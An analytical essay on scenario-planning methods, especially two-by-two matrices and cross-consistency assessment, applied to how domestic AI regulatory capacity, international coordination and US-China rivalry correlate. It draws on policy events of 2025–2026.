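# Morphological analysis and cross-consistency assessment for correlated AI governance variables

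## Which three variables are at issue, and what is a two-by-two matrix?

Morphological analysis is a method for describing possible futures when several uncertain things matter at once. The analyst lists the uncertain features, called variables, and the possible outcomes of each, called values. A combination has one value for every variable and outlines a possible future. In cross-consistency assessment, the analyst compares the values two at a time and rules out every combination containing a pair that could not coexist. A related method, cross-impact balance analysis, scores how strongly each value promotes or hinders the others.

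The word "governance" covers at least three variables, but people who write scenarios about advanced AI often put them all on one scale from weak to strong. Domestic capacity is how far the governments of the leading AI countries can make and enforce binding rules for their own developers. Coordination is how far countries act on shared AI rules, whether among allies only or including rivals. Rivalry is how intensely the great powers, chiefly the United States and China, compete over AI. On a single scale, a world with strict national laws and bitter competition could land in the middle alongside a world with a friendly treaty that nobody enforces, even though a planner would want to tell them apart.

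### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a probability. A scenario describes something that could happen, and is normally one of a set. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 definitions from the scenario-planning literature and counted the words in them. "Future" was the most common with 85 appearances, "possible" and "plausible" had 45 between them, and "consistent" had 16. From the count they assembled a composite definition of a scenario as a story about a possible future, shaped by forces largely outside its users' control, plausible and internally coherent, and belonging to a set whose members differ in ways that matter. The composite leans toward a single school of scenario planning, which produced most of the definitions. Still, the requirement of internal consistency is widespread, and morphological analysis and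 related methods provide a procedure for meeting it.

The Shell planner Pierre Wack made the classic case against relying on forecasts in *Scenarios* (1985). He argued that forecasters usually assume tomorrow's world will look much like today's. They are right often enough to win trust, but wrong when a company most needs warning. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that the US economy would grow 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. Wack did not think better forecasters would solve this, and wanted managers to treat uncertainty as a permanent feature of their business.

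Shell's planners also kept probabilities out of their scenarios. Assigning probabilities requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde explain in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* that the planners thought nobody could draw up such a list for a distant future. The research group Convergence Analysis recommends using both scenario planning and forecasting for AI. Few strategies will work in every scenario, so somebody eventually has to forecast which scenarios are likelier.

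*The Futures Toolkit*, a British government guide, suggests a time horizon of at least five years, and more usually ten to twenty. AI scenarios tend to have shorter horizons. For example, the four in the OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) stop at the end of the decade.

### How to build a two-by-two matrix

The most common way to build scenarios is to cross two uncertainties, each with two extremes, and write a story for each of the four boxes. Derbyshire and colleagues demonstrate the full procedure on an invented mining company that sells rare-earth metals to makers of electric-car batteries and wants to know what it will be worth in five years.

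The planners first list driving forces, meaning anything that could affect that valuation, such as electricity prices, charging networks and rival forms of transport. They group causally linked forces into clusters and keep the clusters that matter most. For each of these, they name two extreme but plausible outcomes. Sales of electric cars might be 20 million or 100 million, and the Bank of England's interest rate might be −2% or 15%. They then use the two most uncertain of these factors as axes, which gives them the four boxes, from low sales with low rates to high sales with high rates. Finally, they add detail to each box and write it up as a story, with events in order and an account of who did what and why.

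The ranking by uncertainty is less reliable than it sounds, because the literature offers little guidance on what planners should measure. Derbyshire and colleagues argue that the relevant uncertainty is whether a factor will end up nearer its low or its high extreme. They would measure it by how much evidence the planners have, and they borrow an example about tennis to show why a probability is not enough. A spectator who knows two evenly matched players well gives each a 50% chance of winning. A spectator who has never heard of either player gives the same estimate but is far more uncertain.

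In practice, a workshop settles this by discussion and a vote. The British government's facilitation worksheet, *Scenarios* (2024), has participants start with at least ten important and uncertain drivers, turn each into a scale between two opposites, sort the scales into two categories, such as technological and social, and vote for one scale in each category. This takes 45 to 60 minutes, and the whole workshop takes three hours and twenty minutes, which makes the format attractive to busy organisations.

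*The Futures Toolkit* tells planners to draw the axes from categories that are independent of each other, so that the four futures contrast. It also allows them to combine a cluster of uncertainties into one overarching axis. A British project on reaching net-zero emissions did this with its axis for "social cohesion and institutional trust", which combined shared versus private ownership, business compliance with emissions targets, and trust in government. This is a merged axis, a single scale that stands for several correlated variables. In AI governance, "weak to strong governance" is also a merged axis.

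According to *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, labelling the ends of an axis "yes" and "no" easily produces a good future, a bad future and a status quo. The stories are more interesting when the two ends are qualitatively different and each has three or four descriptors.

### From Shell to the Global Business Network

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, brought the word "scenario" from Hollywood into military planning. Wack knew Kahn's work and tried it at Shell's French subsidiary at the end of the 1960s. His first matrix crossed the supply of natural gas, large or small, with the French government's oil policy, liberalised or unchanged.

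Wack was unimpressed with the result. Combining two obvious uncertainties gave him "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions", and a later set of four global scenarios, each internally consistent, gave Shell's top managers nothing to act on. The work improved when his team studied the actors one at a time. Iran's interests differed from Saudi Arabia's or Nigeria's, and each country's likely behaviour followed from its own position. Once the planners understood how the parts of the oil system were connected, they saw that many outcomes that had looked open were impossible. Wack, who drew the first two-by-two matrix at Shell, had therefore already met the problem of inconsistent combinations, and he relied on his detailed knowledge of oil to deal with it.

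The matrix spread anyway through the Global Business Network, a consultancy founded by Peter Schwartz and other former Shell employees. The consultancy developed the method into a simple routine for the 1980s, when managers had less time and strategy departments had less money. Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* (1991) spread it further. Scholars call the tradition intuitive logics. A group reasons together about causes and effects, and judges scenarios by whether they are plausible. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still describes this approach as the standard scenario method. *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) found that practitioners interpret the matrix in quite different ways, even within the tradition.

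### The OECD's 2024 matrix

A prominent example of a two-by-two matrix in AI governance comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. On 15 and 16 October 2024, it held a meeting on the futures of global AI governance, with guests from non-member countries, business and trade unions (OECD, 2024). Scenarios from its Expert Group on AI Futures were a key input, according to the OECD's (2025) summary of the group's work. The OECD used a matrix to help derive four scenarios, with axes representing two things a global governance system might prioritise.

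| | Inclusion and access achieved | Inclusion and access neglected |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety and responsibility achieved** | Ideal: trustworthy AI that benefits all | Suboptimal: safety at the expense of access |
| **Safety and responsibility neglected** | Suboptimal: access at the expense of safety | Worst case: neither |

These axes are goals, so they suit a meeting about what governments should aim for. They give the matrix one good corner, one bad corner and two compromises, as yes/no labels tend to do. They do not specify what kind of politics leads to each corner.

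Rivalry is the clearest gap in the matrix. "Managing evolving global power dynamics" was part of a discussion theme under all four scenarios, but rivalry is not an axis and has no value of its own in any box. The United States and China could reach the box with safety but without broad access as enemies, each locking up its best models so that the other could not steal them, or as partners, running a joint safety regime that shuts poorer countries out. A government in Nairobi or Jakarta would need a different policy for each case, but the matrix puts both in the same box.

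### Domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry

AI governance researchers already draw these distinctions. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists proposals for new domestic institutions separately from proposals for bilateral and multilateral agreements. In a scenario study reviewed by Convergence Analysis, Kilian and colleagues treat race dynamics and international governance as two of fourteen variables.

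California's frontier AI law, adopted in September 2025, is an example of domestic capacity. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A state government counts toward domestic capacity here because most of the leading American labs have their headquarters in California. A $1 million penalty may not deter a company with billions in revenue, which matters for capacity because the definition includes enforcement.

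Coordination can advance without the United States. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) notes that at a summit in Kuala Lumpur in May 2025, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Gulf Cooperation Council and China agreed to develop a joint framework for data security. This is a modest example because the parties only agreed to develop a framework, and its subject is data more than AI models.

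Rivalry can evidently intensify or ease within a few months, much faster than most legislatures or treaty negotiators work. In April 2025, for example, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier export limits. In July the government reversed course.

Each of the three can change while another stays put:

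- **Capacity and coordination:** California bound its developers in 2025 without any other government signing anything.
- **Coordination and rivalry:** Washington and Moscow both signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and carried on with their own arms race.
- **Rivalry and capacity:** The H20 restriction sharpened the contest over chips and gave neither Washington nor Beijing any new power over how its own labs train or release models.

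### Why two variables can look like one

Many people treat the three variables as one, even though they can vary separately. They may do so for several reasons, which call for different responses.

Sometimes the definitions overlap. The H20 restriction is an American rule that binds an American company, so a loose definition of domestic capacity would count it. Any definition of rivalry would also count it. An analyst who used both definitions would find capacity and rivalry rising together only because the same rule was counted twice. A similar problem arises if coordination means "the great powers get along" and rivalry means "they do not". To avoid these overlaps, capacity can cover rules on how developers build and release AI, rivalry can cover measures aimed at the other power, and coordination can cover joint action on shared rules, whether or not the parties get along.

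Sometimes one variable causes the other. A government that fears losing a race may hold back from regulating its own labs, so intense rivalry can lead to weak domestic rules. Redefining the variables would not remove that link, because it comes from how governments behave. The two variables may also share a cause. A serious AI accident could push legislatures to pass domestic laws and diplomats towards an agreement in the same year. Capacity and coordination would then rise together, although neither caused the other to rise.

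One way to tell these apart is to describe a world in which one variable changes and the other does not. If the description contradicts itself, the definitions overlap and need rewriting. If it is coherent but hard to believe, the link is empirical, and the next step is to imagine an outside event that directly changes only the first variable. For example, a new leader in Beijing or Washington might call off the race for reasons unrelated to AI. If domestic regulation would then increase, rivalry was holding it back. If nothing would change until the next accident, a shared cause is the better explanation, and easing tensions would not lead to stronger domestic laws. Both mechanisms can operate at once, and there are few historical AI cases with which to separate them.

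## What is gained and lost by merging the variables into one axis?

If planners keep domestic capacity, coordination and rivalry separate and give each two values, they get eight combinations. Adding another two-valued uncertainty, such as whether AI progress is fast or slow, makes sixteen. Merging the three governance variables into a single two-valued axis reduces the total to four. Planners who merge them usually know they are simplifying and have good reasons for it.

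### Why planners merge

Hardly anyone can keep sixteen scenarios apart. A minister may remember two or three contrasts from a scenario report, and only those can influence a decision. Four scenarios with memorable names fit on a page, and a board can debate all of them in an afternoon.

Limited time is another reason to work with few variables. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* (Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that have thinned out their strategy teams and cannot wait six months for scenarios. Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, began work in January 2025 and needed scenarios by mid-March to inform a draft strategy due in May. Its strategy team started with 15 topics and ended up testing two assumptions, about how AI would change the demand for workers and how far the government would intervene, especially in the labour market.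 This produced four scenarios, including the future that Unum's executives already took for granted. The case is weaker support for merging variables, because the team got down to two mostly by choosing between topics.

Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, complain that consultants have made the two-by-two matrix their default method for all scenario work, but call it "a very good one in fact". Futuribles, in *Scenario Building*, lists speed, flexibility and the diversity of the group among the matrix's strengths. The British government's Horizon Scanning Centre, quoted in FoAM's *Scenario Methods*, recommends two axes for checking that a policy would hold up in a range of environments.

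Wright and Cairns's textbook *Scenario Thinking*, quoted in *N-Factorial Scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024), advises planners to merge the two axes if they find one of the four boxes implausible, because the factors on those axes are then not independent. The team can combine them into one factor and use a third as the second axis. A matrix has only four boxes, so it seems wasteful to use one for a future that nobody believes in.

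### How likely are the mixed worlds?

Correlation strengthens the case for merging, because a planner who knows one of three closely correlated variables can guess the other two. A small calculation can roughly estimate how much the guess would miss.

Suppose each of the three variables is equally likely to be good or bad, with low rivalry counted as good. Every pair has the same correlation r, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they always match. A world is pure if all three variables are good or all three are bad, and mixed otherwise.

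1. Take any two variables, code good as 1 and bad as 0, and write p for the chance that both are good. Each variable has a variance of 1/4 and their covariance is p − 1/4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, so r = 4p − 1, and p = (1 + r)/4.
2. Since each value has a 50% chance, "both bad" is exactly as likely as "both good". The two variables therefore match with probability (1 + r)/2 and differ with probability (1 − r)/2.
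3. Three variables make three pairs, so the average number of pairs that differ is 3(1 − r)/2.
4. In a pure world no pair differs. In a mixed world one variable is at odds with the other two, so exactly two pairs differ. The average number of differing pairs is therefore twice the probability of a mixed world.
5. Halving the result of step 3 gives the probability of a mixed world: 3(1 − r)/4.

| Correlation r | Two given variables differ | The world is mixed |
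|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 7.5% |

The first row is easy to check by counting, since six of the eight combinations are mixed. If the three pairs have different correlations, the formula still works with their average in place of r. All the numbers are illustrative, since the values of r are invented and real variables need not have even odds of turning out well or badly.

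Someone who favours merging can point to the row for 0.8. At that correlation, a planner who crossed capacity with coordination would write half of the stories about two boxes with a 5% chance each. It would be more efficient to merge the two variables and use the spare axis for something unrelated.

But 15% is roughly a one-in-seven chance that the future lies outside the merged axis. At a correlation of 0.6, which most social scientists would call strong, the chance is nearly one in three. The mixed worlds become negligible only when the variables move together very closely, and even then only in the sense that they are unlikely.

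Dropping the mixed worlds because they are improbable fits badly with the tradition that produced the matrix. Shell's planners kept probabilities out of their scenarios, and Ramirez and colleagues still ask for scenarios that are plausible rather than probable. Wright and Cairns's rule is stricter, since it applies only when a box is implausible, and a future with a 5% chance can be plausible.

The rule can discard a combination that a team considers possible. Suppose the team crosses capacity with coordination and decides that countries which cannot bind their own developers could never run a working joint regime. That empties one box and leaves three: both strong, both weak, and strong national rules without coordination. Merging the two variables keeps the first two as the ends of the new axis but discards the third, although the team had no objection to it. California's 2025 law was a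 small step towards that third combination.

### What a merged axis cannot show

Roth and colleagues illustrate the problem with a scale from capitalism to socialism, which has no place for feudalism, despotism and other systems that are neither. The omission is easy to miss until the scale is split into two yes/no questions, whether a society is capitalist and whether it is socialist. These questions give four possible combinations, including "both", which covers the various mixtures, and "neither", which covers the systems the scale left out.

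Roth and colleagues also split the axes of a published matrix about the digital transformation. One axis runs from laissez-faire to proactive public policy, and the other from managing business processes to managing through community and collaboration. Splitting each axis in two gives four yes/no factors and sixteen combinations. The matrix showed four of these, and Roth and colleagues object that it dropped the other twelve without comment. That count slightly overstates the loss, because some of the twelve require a government to be both laissez-faire and proactive, which many readers would call a contradiction. Splitting an axis recovers missing scenarios but also produces impossible ones, so someone has to sort them.

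In its guide to the two-by-two matrix, the United Nations' development agency, UNDP, tells planners to make the ends of each axis clear and specific. It suggests an axis for the pace of AI adoption that runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption". This axis combines speed and evenness, so it leaves out rapid but uneven adoption, which many people would consider the most likely outcome.

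An axis from weak to strong governance has the same fault, and it is worse in the middle, where all six mixed worlds must be placed. Adding a "medium" box would not distinguish them.

The merged axis also turns a causal claim into a definition. If "strong governance" includes low rivalry, every scenario at the strong end combines low rivalry between great powers with strict domestic rules, which suggests that low rivalry leads to strict rules. It may, or the two may share a cause. Readers cannot tell which from the scenarios, or even see that the question is disputed, because the definition already ties the two together. Planners also lose the ability to test a policy that affects only one variable. Funding a better national regulator should raise capacity, but on the merged axis this can only be shown as a move towards "strong", which also lowers rivalry for no reason.

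Defenders of the method can answer part of this by pointing to its influence diagrams. In the standard procedure that Derbyshire and colleagues describe, planners draw one for each cluster of driving forces, with arrows from causes to effects. A team that keeps the diagram states its causal claim openly, so anyone can challenge an arrow. But readers of the final report mostly see the matrix and may not see the diagram.

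### How planners use the axes in practice

Merging variables into one axis is more of a problem when people understand that axis differently, as they may. For *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique*, van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006) observed professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research for two years. Axes are supposed to align people with different views of the future, but at this institute they did not. Three ideas of what the axes were for coexisted there: a backbone, a building scaffold and a foundation.

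The study covers one institute, but its metaphors of scaffold and backbone matter for merging. If a team treats the "weak to strong governance" axis as a scaffold, which builders remove once the building stands, its writers can still put a mixed world into the finished story. If the team treats the axis as the backbone, the story has to follow it, and the writers have to leave the mixed world out. Two colleagues could agree to the same merged axis with these different expectations and discover the difference only when they read each other's drafts.

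Ramirez and Wilkinson found a similar split between two readings of the matrix, as a grid or as frames. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* illustrates the difference with axis labels, which are categories such as "yes" and "no" in a grid and directions such as "more" and "less" in frames. A mixed world has no box in a grid, while in frames it sits somewhere near the centre, in the same position as other mixed worlds that have little in common with it. Neither reading therefore solves the merged axis's problem with mixed worlds. Ramirez and Wilkinson did not conclude that planners should abandon the matrix, but they wanted planners to choose a reading deliberately and stop assuming that the method is easy.

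Another criticism is that the matrix often generates "merely 4 different scenarios" (Garvey and Svendsen, 2024, *The Role of the Scenario and Its Re-assessment*). Defenders can reply that the small number is intentional and that the four boxes are only a start. The Horizon Scanning Centre describes two-axis scenarios as high-level sketches to which planners can add detail later. For example, the story in the "strong governance" box might mention that rivalry is still intense.

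This partly works, because a skilled writer can put one mixed world into each box. But the matrix doesn't help the writer choose which one, and a reader comparing two boxes would not know whether they differ because of the axis or the added detail. Planners could also put mixed worlds at the ends of the axis, for example "strict national laws, no treaty" against "a treaty, few national laws". That follows the advice to make the ends qualitatively different, and it would probably lead to better stories than "weak" and "strong". The axis would still show only two of the eight combinations, though, and the pure worlds would now be missing.

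Even Roth and colleagues, who want planners to use more factors, recommend their approach mainly for cases where a two-by-two matrix simplifies too much. In other cases, they write, the matrix "will certainly suffice", as long as each axis divides the possibilities cleanly.

### Three ways to merge

Planners can merge variables by adding them up, by letting one stand for the rest, or by holding one constant. The losses differ.

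A **composite score** gives each variable a number and adds the numbers. If each of the three variables has two values, a world with two or three good values might count as strong governance, and any other world as weak. But adding lets good values make up for a bad one. A world with strict national laws, joint rules among allies, and an all-out race between the United States and China would count as strong governance. Scoring each world by its worst variable avoids this, but then all six worlds with both good and bad values count as weak.

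A **stand-in** is one variable that the planner uses to represent the whole group. Derbyshire and colleagues use one in their mining example, where the Bank of England's base rate is a proxy for interest rates in general. For governance, the axis might be whether the American government can stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Readers know what such an axis measures and can check later which end came true, but they may forget that it doesn't directly measure coordination or rivalry.

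A **background assumption** fixes one variable and leaves the other two free. The planner writes "rivalry stays intense" at the top of the report and crosses capacity with coordination. This avoids a merged axis, but capacity and coordination take up both axes, leaving none for the pace of AI progress.

We can extend the calculation above to compare them. In a mixed world, one variable does not match the other two, and by symmetry each of the three is equally likely to be the mismatched one.

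| Way of merging | How often it misstates a variable at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Composite score, majority decides | Each variable 5% of the time |
| Stand-in | The stand-in never, each of the others 10% |
| Background assumption | The fixed variable 50%, the others never |

The composite score makes the fewest errors, but readers cannot tell which variable an error is in. I give little weight to the 50% for the background assumption because it follows from giving every value even odds. Planners would normally fix only a variable they felt sure about.

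Which variable to fix depends on the time horizon. Treaties usually take years, so a plan for the next eighteen months can fairly safely fix coordination at its present level. Fixing rivalry is riskier because it can change within months.

### When merging is harmless

Merging the variables does no harm when the mixed worlds call for the same decisions as the pure ones. Whether they do depends on the decision at least as much as on the correlation between the variables. Planners can check this by wind-tunnelling, which means rating every strategy in every scenario.

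*Exploring the Use of Scenarios* describes an American fish and wildlife agency that rated the usefulness of ten strategies in four scenarios. Four strategies got the same rating throughout. For example, finding new sources of revenue was always highly useful, and reorganising into regional offices was always of little use. For those four decisions, the agency could have merged all its scenarios and lost nothing. But modifying water infrastructure was highly useful in one scenario and of little use in the other three, so merging that scenario into a neighbouring one would have hidden the only reason to consider the project.

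To apply this to a governance axis, a planner lists the options, rates them in all eight worlds, and compares each mixed world with the pure world at the end of the axis where readers would place it. If the two worlds in every pair share a best option, the merger is harmless for that decision. A mixed world that matches only the opposite end fails this test, because readers will place it near the wrong end and choose the wrong option.

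A small country's regulator deciding whether to train technical staff can use the merged axis, because it would probably want them in all eight worlds. A foundation choosing between funding treaty negotiations and funding lawyers to draft national laws needs the separate variables. The negotiations look like the better investment if governments can control their developers but do not coordinate, and the lawyers look better if governments coordinate but cannot enforce anything at home. The foundation's choice matters most in these two worlds, but the merged axis puts both in the middle.

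Merging highly correlated variables is still a problem if mistakes are expensive. Suppose r is 0.9 and a company's plan would lose $100 million in any mixed world. The expected loss is 7.5% of that, or $7.5 million, which would pay for many longer workshops. If the same mistake cost $10,000, the expected loss would be $750, and the company should clearly merge the variables.

Planners have to run the check before merging the variables, because they can't rate the mixed worlds without first writing them down. The check also covers only the decisions on the planner's list. A company that writes scenarios for its own board can make that list fairly complete, but a public report on AI governance has readers in ministries, labs and foundations whose decisions its writers may never hear about.

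## How closely do capacity, coordination and rivalry move together?

The correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 in the calculation above are invented, and the history of AI governance is too short for us to measure real ones. But it contains enough events, most from 2025 and 2026, to check the usual explanations for why two of the variables should move together. The explanation matters as much as the correlation, because a correlation that depends on one president's preferences could disappear at the next election.

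### Capacity and rivalry

People give two opposite accounts of how rivalry relates to domestic capacity. In one, a government that fears losing the race regulates its own developers lightly, so intense rivalry comes with weak capacity. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the European think tank CFG, argues that market pressure and geopolitical competition both reward fast deployment over robust safety. In the other, a government that sees AI as a strategic asset takes control of it, so intense rivalry comes with strong capacity.

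American policy in 2025 fits the first story. The Trump administration rescinded Biden-era requirements and argued that too many rules would slow innovation, as Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* recounts. It also tried to stop individual states from regulating AI.

The best evidence that rivalry helped to cause this comes from May 2026, when Trump called off the signing of an executive order on government review of advanced models. He cancelled the ceremony hours before it began, reportedly after phone calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. According to Lawfare, the loudest public objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. Twelve days later Trump signed a weaker version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The draft gave the government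 90 days of access to a model before release. The signed order allows up to 30 days, makes the arrangement voluntary, and rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

This is suggestive, but companies that dislike regulation have a reason to bring up China whether or not they are worried about it. Some objectors also worried that voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

Something like that happened within days of Trump signing the order on 2 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, and the public lost access to both. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July. In the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner calls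 the framework "voluntary" in name only. His *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the administration had still not published the framework in October.

In June, a government in a tense race took control of its developers. This seems to support the second story, but there are two problems with that reading.

One is double counting. The action belongs mainly under capacity, because Americans as well as foreigners lost access to Fable. Governments normally use export controls to keep technology from foreigners, and the Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but entering it under rivalry as well would repeat the mistake described earlier with the H20 chip.

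The other problem is timing. Rivalry with China was much the same on 2 June, when the administration disclaimed licensing, as on 12 June, when it blocked a product, so rivalry cannot explain the change. Mythos's hacking ability, which Anthropic had announced in April and which prompted the executive order, is a better candidate. The Defense Department's legal and political dispute with Anthropic, which began in February, is another, but it cannot be the whole explanation because the government also held back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had signed its own contract with the Defense Department. Fear of what the models could do probably influenced American policy more than fear of China did in those weeks, though the two are hard to separate when the feared hackers may be Chinese.

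China combines intense rivalry with binding domestic rules. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, says in a piece warning Washington against the same path that China's government can veto which AI products citizens use and what those products may say. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. But the Communist Party controlled online speech long before there was talk of an AI race, so these rules are weak evidence that rivalry creates capacity. They also mostly cover content, and regulators who can stop a chatbot from discussing Tiananmen Square may still not know whether the lab behind it is training something dangerous.

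The European Union moved the other way. In July 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, attributes Europe's wider retreat to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and a desire for growth. This resembles the first story, with economic competition in place of great-power rivalry. The European case should count for less here, because Europe has few frontier developers to govern.

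Most of this evidence also concerns governments' choices rather than their capacity to act. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that the United States can regulate its AI industry if it wants to but currently prefers to shield it. The June export controls showed that the administration could halt a release, an ability it had barely used in its first sixteen months. Rivalry may therefore make a government less willing to regulate without making it less able to, and an analyst who treats deregulation as incapacity will overstate the link between rivalry and capacity. I would not assume that this correlation is strong, or even negative.

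### Coordination and rivalry

People usually assume that rivals do not cooperate, and in March 2026 that looked right. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that competition between the United States and China had stalled talks on global AI governance. They thought enforceable agreements were politically untenable for both countries because Washington had no incentive to restrict its own industry by treaty and Beijing could not accept inspectors examining confidential model weights and training processes. CFG adds a technical obstacle, which is that satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether its computers are training a harmless chatbot or a military system.

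The autumn of 2026 complicated this picture:

- **23–25 September:** During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a notice from the Chinese state news agency.
- **By 11 November:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing a dialogue in Shenzhen that would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).
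- **16 November:** The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent.
- **19 November:** Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).
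- **20 November:** Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

In a single week, Washington tightened the chip restrictions and reached an agreement with Beijing on military AI. Bessent saw no contradiction between the two. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says that the agreement has "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs must keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models.

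The agreement is modest. The report rests on Bessent's account, and his wording varied. He said at one point that humans had to be involved in "any military decisions", and at another that they had to be involved only in major operations, which would exempt many drones. He did not mention any way to check compliance. The incident channel is also vague. Days before the summit, public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

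Even so, rivals had a reason to agree on these subjects. An accidental war would hurt both countries, and neither gives up any advantage in chips or models by keeping a human in the chain of command. A cap on the size of training runs would be different, because a country that kept to the cap while its rival cheated could fall behind. If this is right, rivalry limits which subjects countries agree on more than whether they agree at all. The autumn's events are also consistent with Wilkinson and colleagues, who had allowed for limited coordination in narrow domains.

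Rivalry can even encourage coordination among allies. The United States leads a coalition called Pax Silica, whose members cooperate to secure supply chains and gain economic advantage. It is a borderline case because it deals with supply chains more than with shared AI rules, but as in military alliances, a common opponent gives countries a reason to work together. The sign of the correlation between rivalry and coordination therefore depends on who is coordinating. Intense rivalry makes agreements that include the rival harder to reach and agreements that exclude it easier, and a coordination scale from "low" to "high" would not distinguish the two effects.

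Scenario writers sometimes merge coordination and rivalry into one variable. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report by the UK Government Office for Science, uses six uncertainties. One of them, "global cooperation", covers both how far nations cooperate on AI and whether competition and militarisation worsen conflict. The events of the third week of November 2026 would be hard to place on that single scale.

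Larger groups of countries have coordinated less. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but neither can enforce anything. As the AI Impact Summit opened in New Delhi in February 2026, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that the summit would produce no meaningful governance agreement, partly because the platform was too crowded. Trump opposed global rules in November, which makes a broad treaty less likely while he is in office, even though he has been willing to deal with Xi directly.

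### Could a crisis produce coordination?

A severe accident could change this relationship quickly. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction become too serious to ignore. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would veto them. They point to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, after which countries agreed to binding safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked.

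Chernobyl does not show whether a crisis can force agreement between countries whose rivalry stays intense. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had already begun to meet in 1985, so rivalry was easing when the reactor exploded. Either the disaster or the improving relations may have produced the conventions, or both may have been necessary.

The three crises that the paper studies in detail had mixed results. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III banking rules. WannaCry, a wave of ransomware attacks in 2017, led countries to strengthen their national cyber authorities and helped clarify which state behaviour in cyberspace was unacceptable. The response to COVID-19 was disjointed. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the outcome depends on whether leaders frame the event as a shared crisis, whether someone has legitimate authority to act,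 whether suitable institutions already exist, and whether the main players' incentives align. The opportunity to act is also brief, because attention moves on.

These cases show that coordination can rise suddenly without relations slowly improving first. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because the paper compares responses to well-known crises and so leaves out accidents that changed nothing. WannaCry is also an example of a shared cause, since it raised domestic capacity and, to a lesser extent, coordination.

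### Capacity and coordination

A government can sign an agreement it has no power to carry out. Whether it needs control over its AI developers depends on what it has promised.

The agreement on military AI requires almost no capacity to regulate AI companies. A president can order his own armed forces to keep humans involved in military decisions, and no AI company has to change how it trains or releases a model.

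The incident channel needs somewhat more capacity. A government could install the phone line in a week, but Washington can warn Beijing about a rogue model only if it knows about the model. Wilkinson and colleagues report that private companies hold most of the relevant data on AI failures. Regulators mostly depend on what developers choose to tell them, and they are also short of money. In 2023, Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, while one industry estimate puts the biggest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at $527 billion.

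An agreement to limit training or to hold back dangerous models needs the most capacity, and American law is a serious obstacle. According to Just Security, courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing scheme unless an existing statute or a new law from Congress authorised it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to regulate. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. An American president could therefore agree to a joint cap that no official had the power to impose.

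Weak capacity makes an agreement with Beijing fragile but not impossible. In June 2026, the administration took two models away from the public and delayed a third without a licensing law. A government might therefore carry out an agreement through export controls and requests that companies do not dare refuse. But such pressure may not last. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, and a company that expected to win in court could refuse the next request. Beijing would also have little reason to trust a promise that depended on improvised measures and an unpublished framework.

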